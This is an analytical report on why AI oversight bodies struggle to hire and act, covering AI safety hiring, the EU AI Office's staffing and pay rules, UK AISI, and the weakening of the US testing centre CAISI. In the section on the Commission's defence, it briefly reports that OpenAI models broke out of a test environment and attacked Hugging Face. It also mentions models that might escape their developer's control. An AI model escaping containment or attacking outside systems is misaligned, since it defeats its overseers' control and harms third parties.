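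Grantmaking is an extreme case of the puzzle noted earlier, in which employers receive hundreds of applications and still leave posts unfilled for months.

One explanation is that the applicants lack the skill. In the 25 interviews with employers and experienced professionals described earlier, a recruiter reported meeting candidates who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, and other interviewees said that many genuine applicants could not do the work when tested.

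Another explanation is that recruiters cannot recognise the skill. One person who screened candidates had instructions to look for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, with no agreed definition of these. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that depended on familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. In the smaller study, some organisations put commitment first and others professional competence, so a candidate ranked first by one might not be shortlisted by another. A reader of that study blamed organisations that cannot define what they need and that treat every non-technical job as "generalist" when each is a specialism.

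An imperfect screening can also make a good pool of applicants look bad. Suppose 500 people apply, 20 of them could do the job, and the first screening passes 80% of those 20 and 10% of everyone else. It passes 16 able people and 48 others, so three-quarters of the shortlist cannot do the job. The employer may conclude that the applicants were poor, and will not know that the screening rejected four able people.

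The remaining explanation is that employers ask for too much. Topaz and colleagues list three core requirements: commitment to reducing AI risk, meaningful knowledge of the field and general competence. If one applicant in five meets each requirement, independently of the others, the number who meet all three is:

500 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 4

If the employer instead teaches knowledge of the field after hiring, the number rises to 20. With these invented figures, an employer and a critic could look at the same applications and disagree in good faith about whether there is a shortage.

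AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) gives limited information about what employers ask for. On 17 June the project collected 69 vacancies from eight AI safety organisations. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Just 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. The sample covers only advertised posts at organisations whose job listings a program can read. A count on a single day also over-represents posts that take a long time to fill, which may well be the senior ones. The data cannot show whether the jobs need the experience.

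Better evidence would follow applicants after the decision:

| Explanation | What employers would find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Applicants lack the skill | Rejected applicants do badly on a test of the actual work, even when the assessors do not know their background |
| Recruiters cannot recognise it | Employers rank the same applicants very differently, and interview scores do not predict performance in the job |
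| Requirements are too high | People hired just below the usual bar do about as well as those above it and take up little extra management time |

Nobody appears to have published results like these. Talent Commons could supply some of them if employers also recorded how their recruits performed. The answer may differ from post to post, since an employer can set the wrong requirements and also face a weak pool of candidates.

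### How much a newcomer needs to know

Employers reply that some jobs do require knowledge of AI risk and that nobody can learn it in weeks. Topaz and colleagues separate "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and developing staff. They write that for hard ops, organisations can usually hire an experienced professional who knows nothing about AI safety. In soft ops, a newcomer to the field might run a programme smoothly but miss the most important opportunities.

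The literature review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar argument about field-building. People who train others for the field or advise donors must know which skills it will need and which organisations do good work, and much of that knowledge is tacit. The review's author had organised an effective altruism community and still needed a six-month fellowship to move into this work. When a reader questioned her claim that there were almost no pools of such people outside AI safety, she replied that the people exist but employers have no obvious place to look for them. Another reader objected that the environmental and labour movements have been organising for decades, and that employers might be looking in the wrong places. If so, these posts are hard to fill partly because employers have not searched widely enough.

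Several participants in the interview study thought weeks of preparation were enough for most generalist roles, but they disagreed about research managers. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without a research background, while another thought seniority mattered most. The study also suggests that hiring managers confuse knowledge with commitment. A newcomer who doesn't know the field's vocabulary may still care deeply about AI risk, and a candidate who knows it may have learned little else.

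How much someone needs to know at the start also depends on how soon others would notice their mistakes. According to a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, people who start organisations must constantly make difficult judgements without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. A new programme manager with an experienced supervisor can learn from being corrected. Where supervisors are scarce, employers have more reason to require knowledge in advance, so the shortage described in the first view could cause some of the narrow hiring criticised in the second.

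## Third view: public bodies cannot recruit and keep the people they need

People who hold the third view think that capable candidates exist and that some would like to work for a regulator, but that legislation, budgets and staff rules keep them out or push them to leave. These constraints determine what a government office may pay, whom it may employ and for how long, so it usually can't broaden its hiring as quickly as a think tank, which can rewrite its job advertisement.

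The AI Office is a good test of this view. It has the strongest legal powers over the most capable models, and it hires under the European Commission's general staff rules. UK AISI wants to hire many of the same people, but the British government freed it from much of the usual procedure, and it grew faster.

### How many people work at the AI Office

Published counts of the AI Office's staff conflict, partly because 140 was a target long before it was reported as a headcount. Eunews (2024) reported it as the plan in May 2024, and the European Commission still described it as a plan in March 2025. At about that time, critics in the European Business Review counted only around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act. In May 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) put the staff at 100, with 140 now due by the end of the year.

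The Commission also updates its web page slowly. In May 2026 the page listed more than 125 staff at the AI Office, the same number that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had given in September 2025. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote in answer to a Polish member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported her answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

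That unit, known as A3, supervises the most capable models. Most of the office's other five units do different work, such as promoting AI in robotics and health care, so the office's total headcount is a poor measure of its enforcement staff. Several press counts from the summer of 2026 cover A3 alone. Stan gave 36 people, and the Croatian news site tportal, relaying a Politico report, gave 37. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". No other account reports such a large increase at once, so the reporter was probably describing the existing unit as its powers began. The most recent figure is about 40, from a New York Times article of 27 September that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

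| Date | Whole AI Office | AI safety unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned | – | Eunews |
| Early 2025 | about 85 | – | European Business Review |
| May 2025 | 100; 140 planned by end of year | – | Kroet |
| September 2025 | more than 125; 35 more planned by end of year | – | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández, from the Commission's reply |
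| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | Stan |
| 1 August 2026 | – | 37 | tportal |
| 27 September 2026 | – | about 40 | Uuk, from the New York Times |

The Commission's reply to Parliament is the better source because it comes from the employer and gives both numbers for the same date. The reply and the lower press counts can both be right, since a few people may have left in the meantime or the journalists may not have counted some temporary staff.

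The AI Office has been able to recruit, but it has repeatedly run late. If the critics' count was right, its staff grew by about two-thirds between early 2025 and June 2026. The 35 hires planned for the end of 2025 would have taken it to about 160 staff, but six months later the Commission claimed only "more than 140".

In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). In July 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 jobs for the following year, which may be among the 53. If all 40 are additional and nobody leaves, the office will have about 180 staff by the end of 2027.

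### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, led it in the meantime. During those 18 months the unit was building its team, and the Code of Practice for model providers was written and published.

In December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Delescluse would take over. He started in January 2026. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and about two decades of experience in digital policy, including telecommunications, roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funds. tportal noted that he had no direct experience of AI safety. A critic could take this as proof that the Commission could not attract a specialist. The Commission might equally have wanted someone who knows how to get a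 decision through it, which MATS's interviewees found to be scarce knowledge, and relied on others for technical expertise. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety under Delescluse, came from Google.

The office also needed a lead scientific adviser to keep its work on general-purpose models scientifically sound, above all the testing. When the office was just over 100 days old, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, worried in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission would appoint one of its existing officials. They thought it very unlikely that any EU institution already employed a scientist of the right standing. They also expected the choice to affect later hiring, because good scientists want to work for someone they respect.

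The Commission opened the vacancy in late 2024 and received dozens of applications. It had named nobody by May 2025, and the post was still empty on 19 December, a year after the deadline. (The Commission's list of posts from May 2026 includes the adviser but names no post-holders, so it does not settle whether anyone has since been appointed.)

A year without an appointment, despite dozens of applicants, looks like a procedural failure, but it could also mean that none of the applicants was good enough. The Commission has not said how many were qualified, how many of those were EU citizens or how many withdrew.

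### What the Commission offers a recruit

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is the July call for about 40 people to join the enforcement team, mainly in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. All would be contract agents, a category of temporary staff. The Commission divides contract agents into four function groups, and IV is the highest.

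| Profile | Function group | Main work | Experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | IV | Testing models, investigating possible breaches, watching for new risks | Skills in at least one of ten areas, or a mix of them; no minimum number of years |
| Legal officer | IV | Investigating breaches, drafting guidelines and detailed rules | A law degree and two or three years in relevant EU law, depending on the degree |
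| Operations specialist | IV | Tracking exchanges with providers, preparing briefings, chasing deadlines | A background in coordination, project management or office processes; no minimum number of years |
| Paralegal | III | Legal research, managing case files and evidence | A relevant diploma and two years' experience |

The ten technical areas range from model evaluation and security to forecasting and computer hardware. Two of the four profiles are for lawyers and paralegals, and a third is for what AI safety organisations would call generalists, so the complaint about research skill in the second view hardly applies here.

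The terms are less inviting. Recruits get a one-year contract in Brussels, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. They must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment.

### Fixed pay scales

AI Office jobs advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay very little tax. Transformer called that pay decent by academic standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Someone who left a $1 million job taxed at 50% for the top of the AI Office's range would take home $120,000 instead of $500,000, even if they paid no tax in the new job.

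Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, pointed out that people in almost any other sector would consider these salaries good. But the Commission has to fit AI specialists into the same scales as everyone else, so a manager who finds an exceptional evaluator cannot simply outbid a company for them. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the scales leave little flexibility to lure people from the private sector.

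Besides Möller, the safety unit still attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Someone who comes from a university may lose no income. The pay gap matters most for people who have recently worked inside an AI company, and a regulator has few other ways to learn how those companies test their models in practice.

### Months of waiting

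Applicants to the 2026 call must also register in the Commission's database for contract staff. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the applications for the best matches and may invite those applicants to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. A candidate could therefore apply in August and hear nothing until a suitable vacancy appeared the following year.

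Recruitment for the office was already taking several months in 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. (His employer is also a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

Delay does more than shorten the list of candidates. The people with the most offers leave first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortlist has ten strong candidates and ten weaker ones. Each month a quarter of the remaining strong candidates take another job, but only one in twenty of the weaker ones do. After six months the list contains:

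strong: 10 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 1.8

weaker: 10 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 7.4

The employer started with as many strong candidates as weaker ones and now has about four weaker candidates for every strong one, although it has not lowered its standards. Higher pay would also help, because fewer people would accept rival offers, but a faster process would cost less.

### Citizenship, nationality and Brussels

The citizenship rule generally excludes American, British, Indian and Chinese specialists who do not also hold an EU passport, though the Commission told Kroet that EU institutions may employ people from elsewhere under certain conditions if the work requires it. It still preferred a European as scientific adviser, perhaps because officials were wary of repeating the dispute over Fiona Scott Morton, an American it appointed as chief economist in 2023. That post has a role in deciding penalties for large technology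 companies, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

Nationality also affects hiring among EU citizens. Transformer reported pressure to balance the staff across all 27 member states, which slowed hiring and shrank the pool further. Baneth doubted that any rule requires this and thought an unspoken political wish for diversity was much more likely. If so, the effect is hard to measure, because nobody has to record that they rejected a candidate for their nationality.

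Location further reduces the number of likely recruits. Siddhi Pal, who researches Europe's AI workforce, said that there are very few AI experts with European nationality and that the best of them often move to the United States for higher pay. Others settle in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. An engineer from one of those places who joins the AI Office has to move to a city where few other employers want their skills, on a contract that guarantees one year of work.

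Pal's evidence also partly supports the first view. If few Europeans can do the work, the AI Office would struggle even if it hired quickly and paid well. But she describes people who leave Europe or avoid Brussels, and better terms might attract some of them.

### Contracts that run out

A six-year limit is a poor fit for work that people learn on the job. In the worked example of the first view, a junior needed five years to become senior. Someone who joined the AI Office on a contract like this and learned at that speed would have one year left to supervise others. They would then leave unless they had found a different kind of post, and the companies they had been investigating would be the most likely to hire them for their knowledge.

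The limit could also weaken the office in a long dispute, because a case against a model provider could outlast the contracts of the people who opened it, while the provider's lawyers stay on. These consequences are inferences, since the office is too young for anyone to have reached six years. Jimmy Farrell, an AI policy expert at the organisation Pour Demain, has asked the Commission for secure contracts as well as competitive pay, according to tportal.

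### How UK AISI hired faster

The British government launched UK AISI in 2023 with £100 million. The AI Office had €46.5 million, less than half as much, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Within three months, UK AISI had hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote. That could be as few as ten people with five years each. By August 2025 the institute employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical.

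A total for 2026 is harder to find, but in June UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people then, most of them with technical backgrounds. UK AISI therefore probably had at least twice as many technical staff working on advanced models as the AI Office, even allowing for specialists outside the safety unit.

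UK AISI's budget is still growing. Mint's *AI oversight* put the government's 2025 award to the institute at £240 million, which probably covers several years at £66 million a year. Before the October 2026 budget, the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* listed the same sum after the budget. This would fund the institute for nearly two years at the current rate, but it is unclear how much will be spent on staff.

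UK AISI had freedoms that the AI Office lacks. It could pay more than typical civil-service salaries, and it accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its founders also deliberately avoided much of the government's normal procedure. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, has compared this approach to "great startups within government". Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who may have made the institute more attractive to others.

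UK AISI had all of these advantages at once, as well as an earlier start, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Open recruitment may have mattered most. UK AISI probably can't match a seven-figure salary either, but it can recruit from anywhere in the world. Its success shows that enough qualified people exist to fill an institute of 250, but it does not prove that enough of them are EU citizens.

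### People who leave

Neither organisation appears to publish how many staff leave each year, so the evidence on keeping people comes from individual cases. At least two members of the AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. The AI Office had succeeded in recruiting these two, who had met the citizenship rule, waited for an offer and accepted a job in Brussels. It is not known whether they left for the pay, the research or something else. Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from UK AISI to the AI Office.

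Another recruit to the safety unit, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and had left by August 2026. Bertuzzi also mentioned a departure in late 2025 that was expected to lead to more changes in the office's leadership. A few departures matter more in a unit of about 40 people than in a large ministry, because each one can remove the only specialist in a subject.

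UK AISI has had turnover too, at least at the top. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Evidently, an institute can be free of civil-service rules and still have unsettled leadership. These changes don't show whether the institute's evaluators and engineers are leaving.

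### Would the British approach work for a regulator?

UK AISI, unlike the AI Office, has no law to enforce. When Transformer asked why the institute had grown so much faster, Uuk suggested that many of its staff could concentrate entirely on advanced models, outside any regulatory environment. That makes the job more attractive to scientists. They can publish, work with AI companies and use some of the most powerful computers in Britain. A technology specialist at the AI Office may do some of the same testing, but also joins case teams and helps write enforcement procedures.

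The two bodies also face different risks when they hire an outsider. If UK AISI recruits an engineer from OpenAI, the engineer may advise former colleagues on how to make a model safer. At the AI Office, the same person might have to investigate those colleagues, and a company facing a large fine would look for any sign of bias. The July call therefore warns applicants about conflict-of-interest rules. A regulator needs formal procedures that a research institute does not, and it may have better reasons to be careful about nationality.

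That argument justifies some of the AI Office's rules but not all of them. Making candidates wait months for an interview and ending contracts after six years do not make investigations fairer. Paying scarce specialists more would not make the office less impartial, and might help its staff resist offers from the companies they supervise. The citizenship rule is the hardest case. The Commission could in principle keep it for officials who decide on penalties and use its existing exception for those who only run tests, but the test results might become evidence in the same penalty cases.

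### The Commission's answer

The Commission disputes that it lacks the people to do the job. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen pointed to the safety unit's technical expertise, particularly in cybersecurity, and to help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Early in 2026, Delescluse told an audience in London that his unit was already in talks with most providers of the most advanced models and could use its legal powers if necessary.

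In September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU was on the front line of AI safety and had access to most of the latest models, which ENISA and others were testing. He also argued that companies must prove that their services are safe, which would mean that the office need not repeat all their work. His remarks appear in *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, a Cypriot news report from Politis.

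This defence is partly right, because the office must have hired some competent people to send its first information requests within a month of gaining its powers. But it could have access and legal powers and still have too few people to examine what it receives. ENISA's help covers cyberattacks and would be less useful for judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

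Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The New York Times article also reported that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. But some of the weakness comes from the law itself. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A fully staffed safety unit would still have been unsure whether it could act.

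## Fourth view: staff lack authority and independence

People who hold the fourth view think that, in much of AI oversight, hiring more staff would change little until staff have more authority and independence. For example, recruitment would not have settled whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face breach. In their view, capable staff are already in post but lack the power to make a company disclose information, to publish their own findings or to stop a release. Some also answer to politicians who can remove them.

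A short calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose companies plan to release 100 models that have a serious flaw. Government testers get access to 80 and find the flaw in half of those, and the people in charge act on one finding in ten. The number of flawed models they stop is:

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4

Twice as many testers might find the flaw in three-quarters of the models they examine, which would raise the total to 6. If the government instead kept the same testers but acted on half of their findings, the total would be 20.

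### Expertise that nobody has to use

The US testing centre, CAISI, is the clearest example. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), it has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

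In June the Commerce Department, which contains CAISSI, imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the controls forced the company to remove public access to both. CAISSI seems to have run its own tests only days earlier, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do. Even so, Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

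So the US government does have some stop authority, but the officials who used it did not have to consult the people who had tested the models. (Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a technical briefing counted.)

CAISSI also depends on companies to let it test their models. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", but they may refuse. A company that dislikes one assessment can therefore withhold its next model, which can weaken a tester's independence even if nobody gives an improper instruction. The executive order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a classified testing process. In a letter to the White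 House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted that the NSA's director would decide when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers.

### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

The evidence is much better for some of the year's events than for others.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns becomes director and loses the post four days later; Chris Fall takes over | Several news organisations and a member of Congress; the motive comes from unnamed officials |
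| 9 June | News breaks that officials have told the centre to stop publishing its assessments | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| 20 July | The Commerce Department confirms that Fall has resigned and that Arvind Raman is acting director | A named department spokesperson |
| 13 August | A senior House Democrat asks the department to explain these events | His published letter |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | His own announcement |
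| 12 October | News breaks of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | News breaks that CAISSI officials have been reporting informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### A centre without a settled head

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Some officials thought the White House had forced him out because of its feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. No official appears to have given that reason publicly. Whatever the motive, the episode could discourage other people who have worked at AI companies from joining regulators and testing institutes, which already struggle to recruit them. These candidates now have reason to fear that a former employer will count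 against them.

Fall was CAISI director for about three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked in his August letter why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The department calls Fall's departure a resignation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official also said his appointment had been understood as temporary from the start.

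Raman already had a large job running the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) announced his confirmation on 6 July, two weeks before he also took on the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. More than three months later the post was still vacant, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

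An acting head can keep tests running, but will find it harder to promise a recruit that the centre's plans will last or to defend an unwelcome finding against a cabinet secretary. The centre had three heads between April and July, so the person accountable for a four-month assessment over that period would have changed while it was under way.

### Findings the public cannot see

The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing while the administration carried out the June executive order. Testing continued internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

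The halt was partial, since two evaluations of Chinese models came out after the reported instruction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. The instruction may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions. Khanna complained that even on Chinese models the centre had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship, although the administration had directed it in its own AI plan to study them and publish where appropriate.

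Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Budd raised the missing reports on 26 June, before the August date that the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued on competitive grounds that outside researchers build on the centre's results and that its reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

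Publication matters especially for a body with no legal powers. If CAISSI finds a dangerous flaw and the company ignores it, a published report lets customers, journalists and foreign regulators respond. An unpublished one is useful only if a powerful official reads it and decides to act.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. These risks justify withholding methods, but they are a weaker reason to withhold the overall result, and an even weaker reason to hide the rules. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators complained in August about an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach to restricting models.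 By then, the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

### Too many people to report to

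Formally, CAISSI's staff answer to its director, who answers to the head of NIST and through him to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, carried by CNA, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months before October. If so, the official who reportedly stopped its publications in June was already one of its managers. That would make the instruction less of an outside intrusion, but it would also mean Fall never had full control of the centre he was supposed to lead.

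Under the plan reported on 12 October, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It did not name the office, so the request could be the October plan taking effect or something separate. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

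The Super Intelligence Force adds another group with an interest in the results. Trump assigned it to coordinate federal AI efforts, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

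In the hypothetical case at the start, a manager sent a warning to two executives, and each assumed the other was dealing with it. A CAISSI tester with an alarming result in October could plausibly have reported it to at least five people: Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton. Informal reporting makes this problem worse because it may leave no record of who saw a finding first or asked for a change. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though none of them described a case in which it had done so.

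### The case for being close to the White House

The same move looks better to people who think the centre's main problem is a lack of influence. The White House official quoted by The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The June export controls support that argument. CAISI was inside the department that formally imposed them and still had little influence, so being independent but far from the decision-makers did not help it much. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

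Britain offers some support. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judged that it has more influence across government than its American counterpart, and pointed to its staff's close links with those in power. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. UK AISI also has outside visibility, however. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities it had found, and none found by CAISSI. (With more than three times the staff, it may simply have found more.)

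If closeness works, the centre's budget should rise and its tests should influence the decision the next time the government considers restricting a model. Outsiders could observe both. If the critics are right, the main sign will be reports that never appear, which is much harder to detect. That is a good reason to combine any move with a right to publish, since an adviser is harder to ignore when the findings will be made public anyway.

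### Ten million dollars

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British figure at almost six times as much. The two accounts are compatible, because Transformer's figure for CAISI includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

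The centre's small budget limits how many models it can test, so its staff's lack of authority and independence cannot explain all of its weakness. But Transformer argued that even British levels of funding might not give the centre the authority to do its job. The centre's responsibilities are not written into law, so an administration that loses interest can take them away.

Members of Congress have proposed the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought this would let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better. The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISSI out of NIST, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety.

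The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that its sponsors had not formally introduced by July, would go further. It would authorise $100 million and have the centre license and oversee the organisations that audit AI companies. The largest developers would have to undergo two audits a year and report serious incidents, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, so the draft would require disclosure but create no new power to stop a release.

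### Is political will the real constraint?

In 2026, some AI safety advocates argued more broadly that oversight is weak mainly because the people with power don't give it priority, and that more research or expertise would do little about that. They cite inexpensive measures that specialists already recommend but few governments require, such as incident reporting and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. In their view, another paper recommending these measures would change nothing if the officials who could impose them had never had a serious conversation about the danger. The advocates therefore want more people to spend their time talking repeatedly to decision-makers instead of writing studies.

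The events of June give this view some support. Within a month, an administration known for its hands-off approach asked companies to submit models for review, restricted two of them and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third. Senior officials had begun to take the risk of cyberattacks more seriously, but Congress had passed no new law and CAISSI had not suddenly grown.

Critics doubt that the measures already on the list are enough, even for the near future. The advocates reply that adopting the measures is the way to find out, because incident reports and tests produce the evidence. That is a fair answer, but it still requires expertise, since somebody has to recognise when the evidence shows that a measure is failing. Other critics fear that alarmed politicians will lock in bad rules before anyone understands the problem. Advocates who expect a catastrophe within a few years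 consider delay the greater danger, so the disagreement depends largely on how likely and how near people think that catastrophe is. The advocates also have an interest in the outcome, because their organisations would gain money and recruits if their argument prevailed.

However, an official may want to act but lack the legal power, as may have happened to the AI Office over Hugging Face. In Washington, the government had found a power it could use, but when it used that power depended on its priorities. A statutory duty exists partly to keep oversight going after political attention has moved elsewhere.

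### Regulate first, catch up later

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that it would be very difficult for a government to reach a level of technical competence similar to that of the AI companies. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said that investors who expect enormous profits allow the companies to pay far higher salaries, and that correcting the imbalance would take a long time. He said the first step was probably to hold the companies more accountable and regulate them more seriously.

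He argued that about five years earlier, companies had published most of their research, so independent scientists understood how the most advanced systems worked and could check them for safety. Companies now released very little, he said, and no law required independent oversight. The EU has since become a partial exception. He wanted independent experts to test each model and to see the data and training methods behind it, its safeguards and how the company monitors its use.

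This would reduce the number of experts a government has to employ. An official who can demand a company's test records needs the skill to judge whether they are sound, but this takes less staff time than repeating every test. University researchers could do some of the checking without giving up their posts, but their number is also limited, and some depend on AI companies for funding or future jobs.

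### Authority without expertise

The main objection to the fourth view is that officials who have power but little understanding will make bad decisions, or decisions they cannot enforce. Suppose the testers in the calculation above are so inexperienced that they find only one flaw in twenty. Even a government that acts on every finding then stops 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 = 4 flawed models, the same number as at the start. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A poorly informed government with strong powers may also block safe models, and companies may then persuade politicians to take those powers away.

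The June export controls show how this can happen. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know their legal basis, a technology company sued, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls entirely by the end of the month. Supporters of the fourth view can reply that the government had experts and did not rely on them, but they would then be conceding that the value of a power to stop releases depends on the quality of the advice behind it.

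Writing the rules also takes expertise. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. There is no standard process yet for testing agents in real-world conditions, so a law that only required companies to pass a safety test could produce many meaningless passes.

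In response, those who want to regulate first argue that legal duties create the jobs that attract experts. A company that must undergo two audits a year has to pay auditors, and a regulator with a statutory task has a stronger claim on the budget than one with a voluntary agreement. Transformer suggested that a legal footing would help CAISSI attract talent by making it more stable. The AI Office is the best evidence so far. Its enforcement jobs exist because the AI Act gave it work, and it hired most of its specialists after the law passed.

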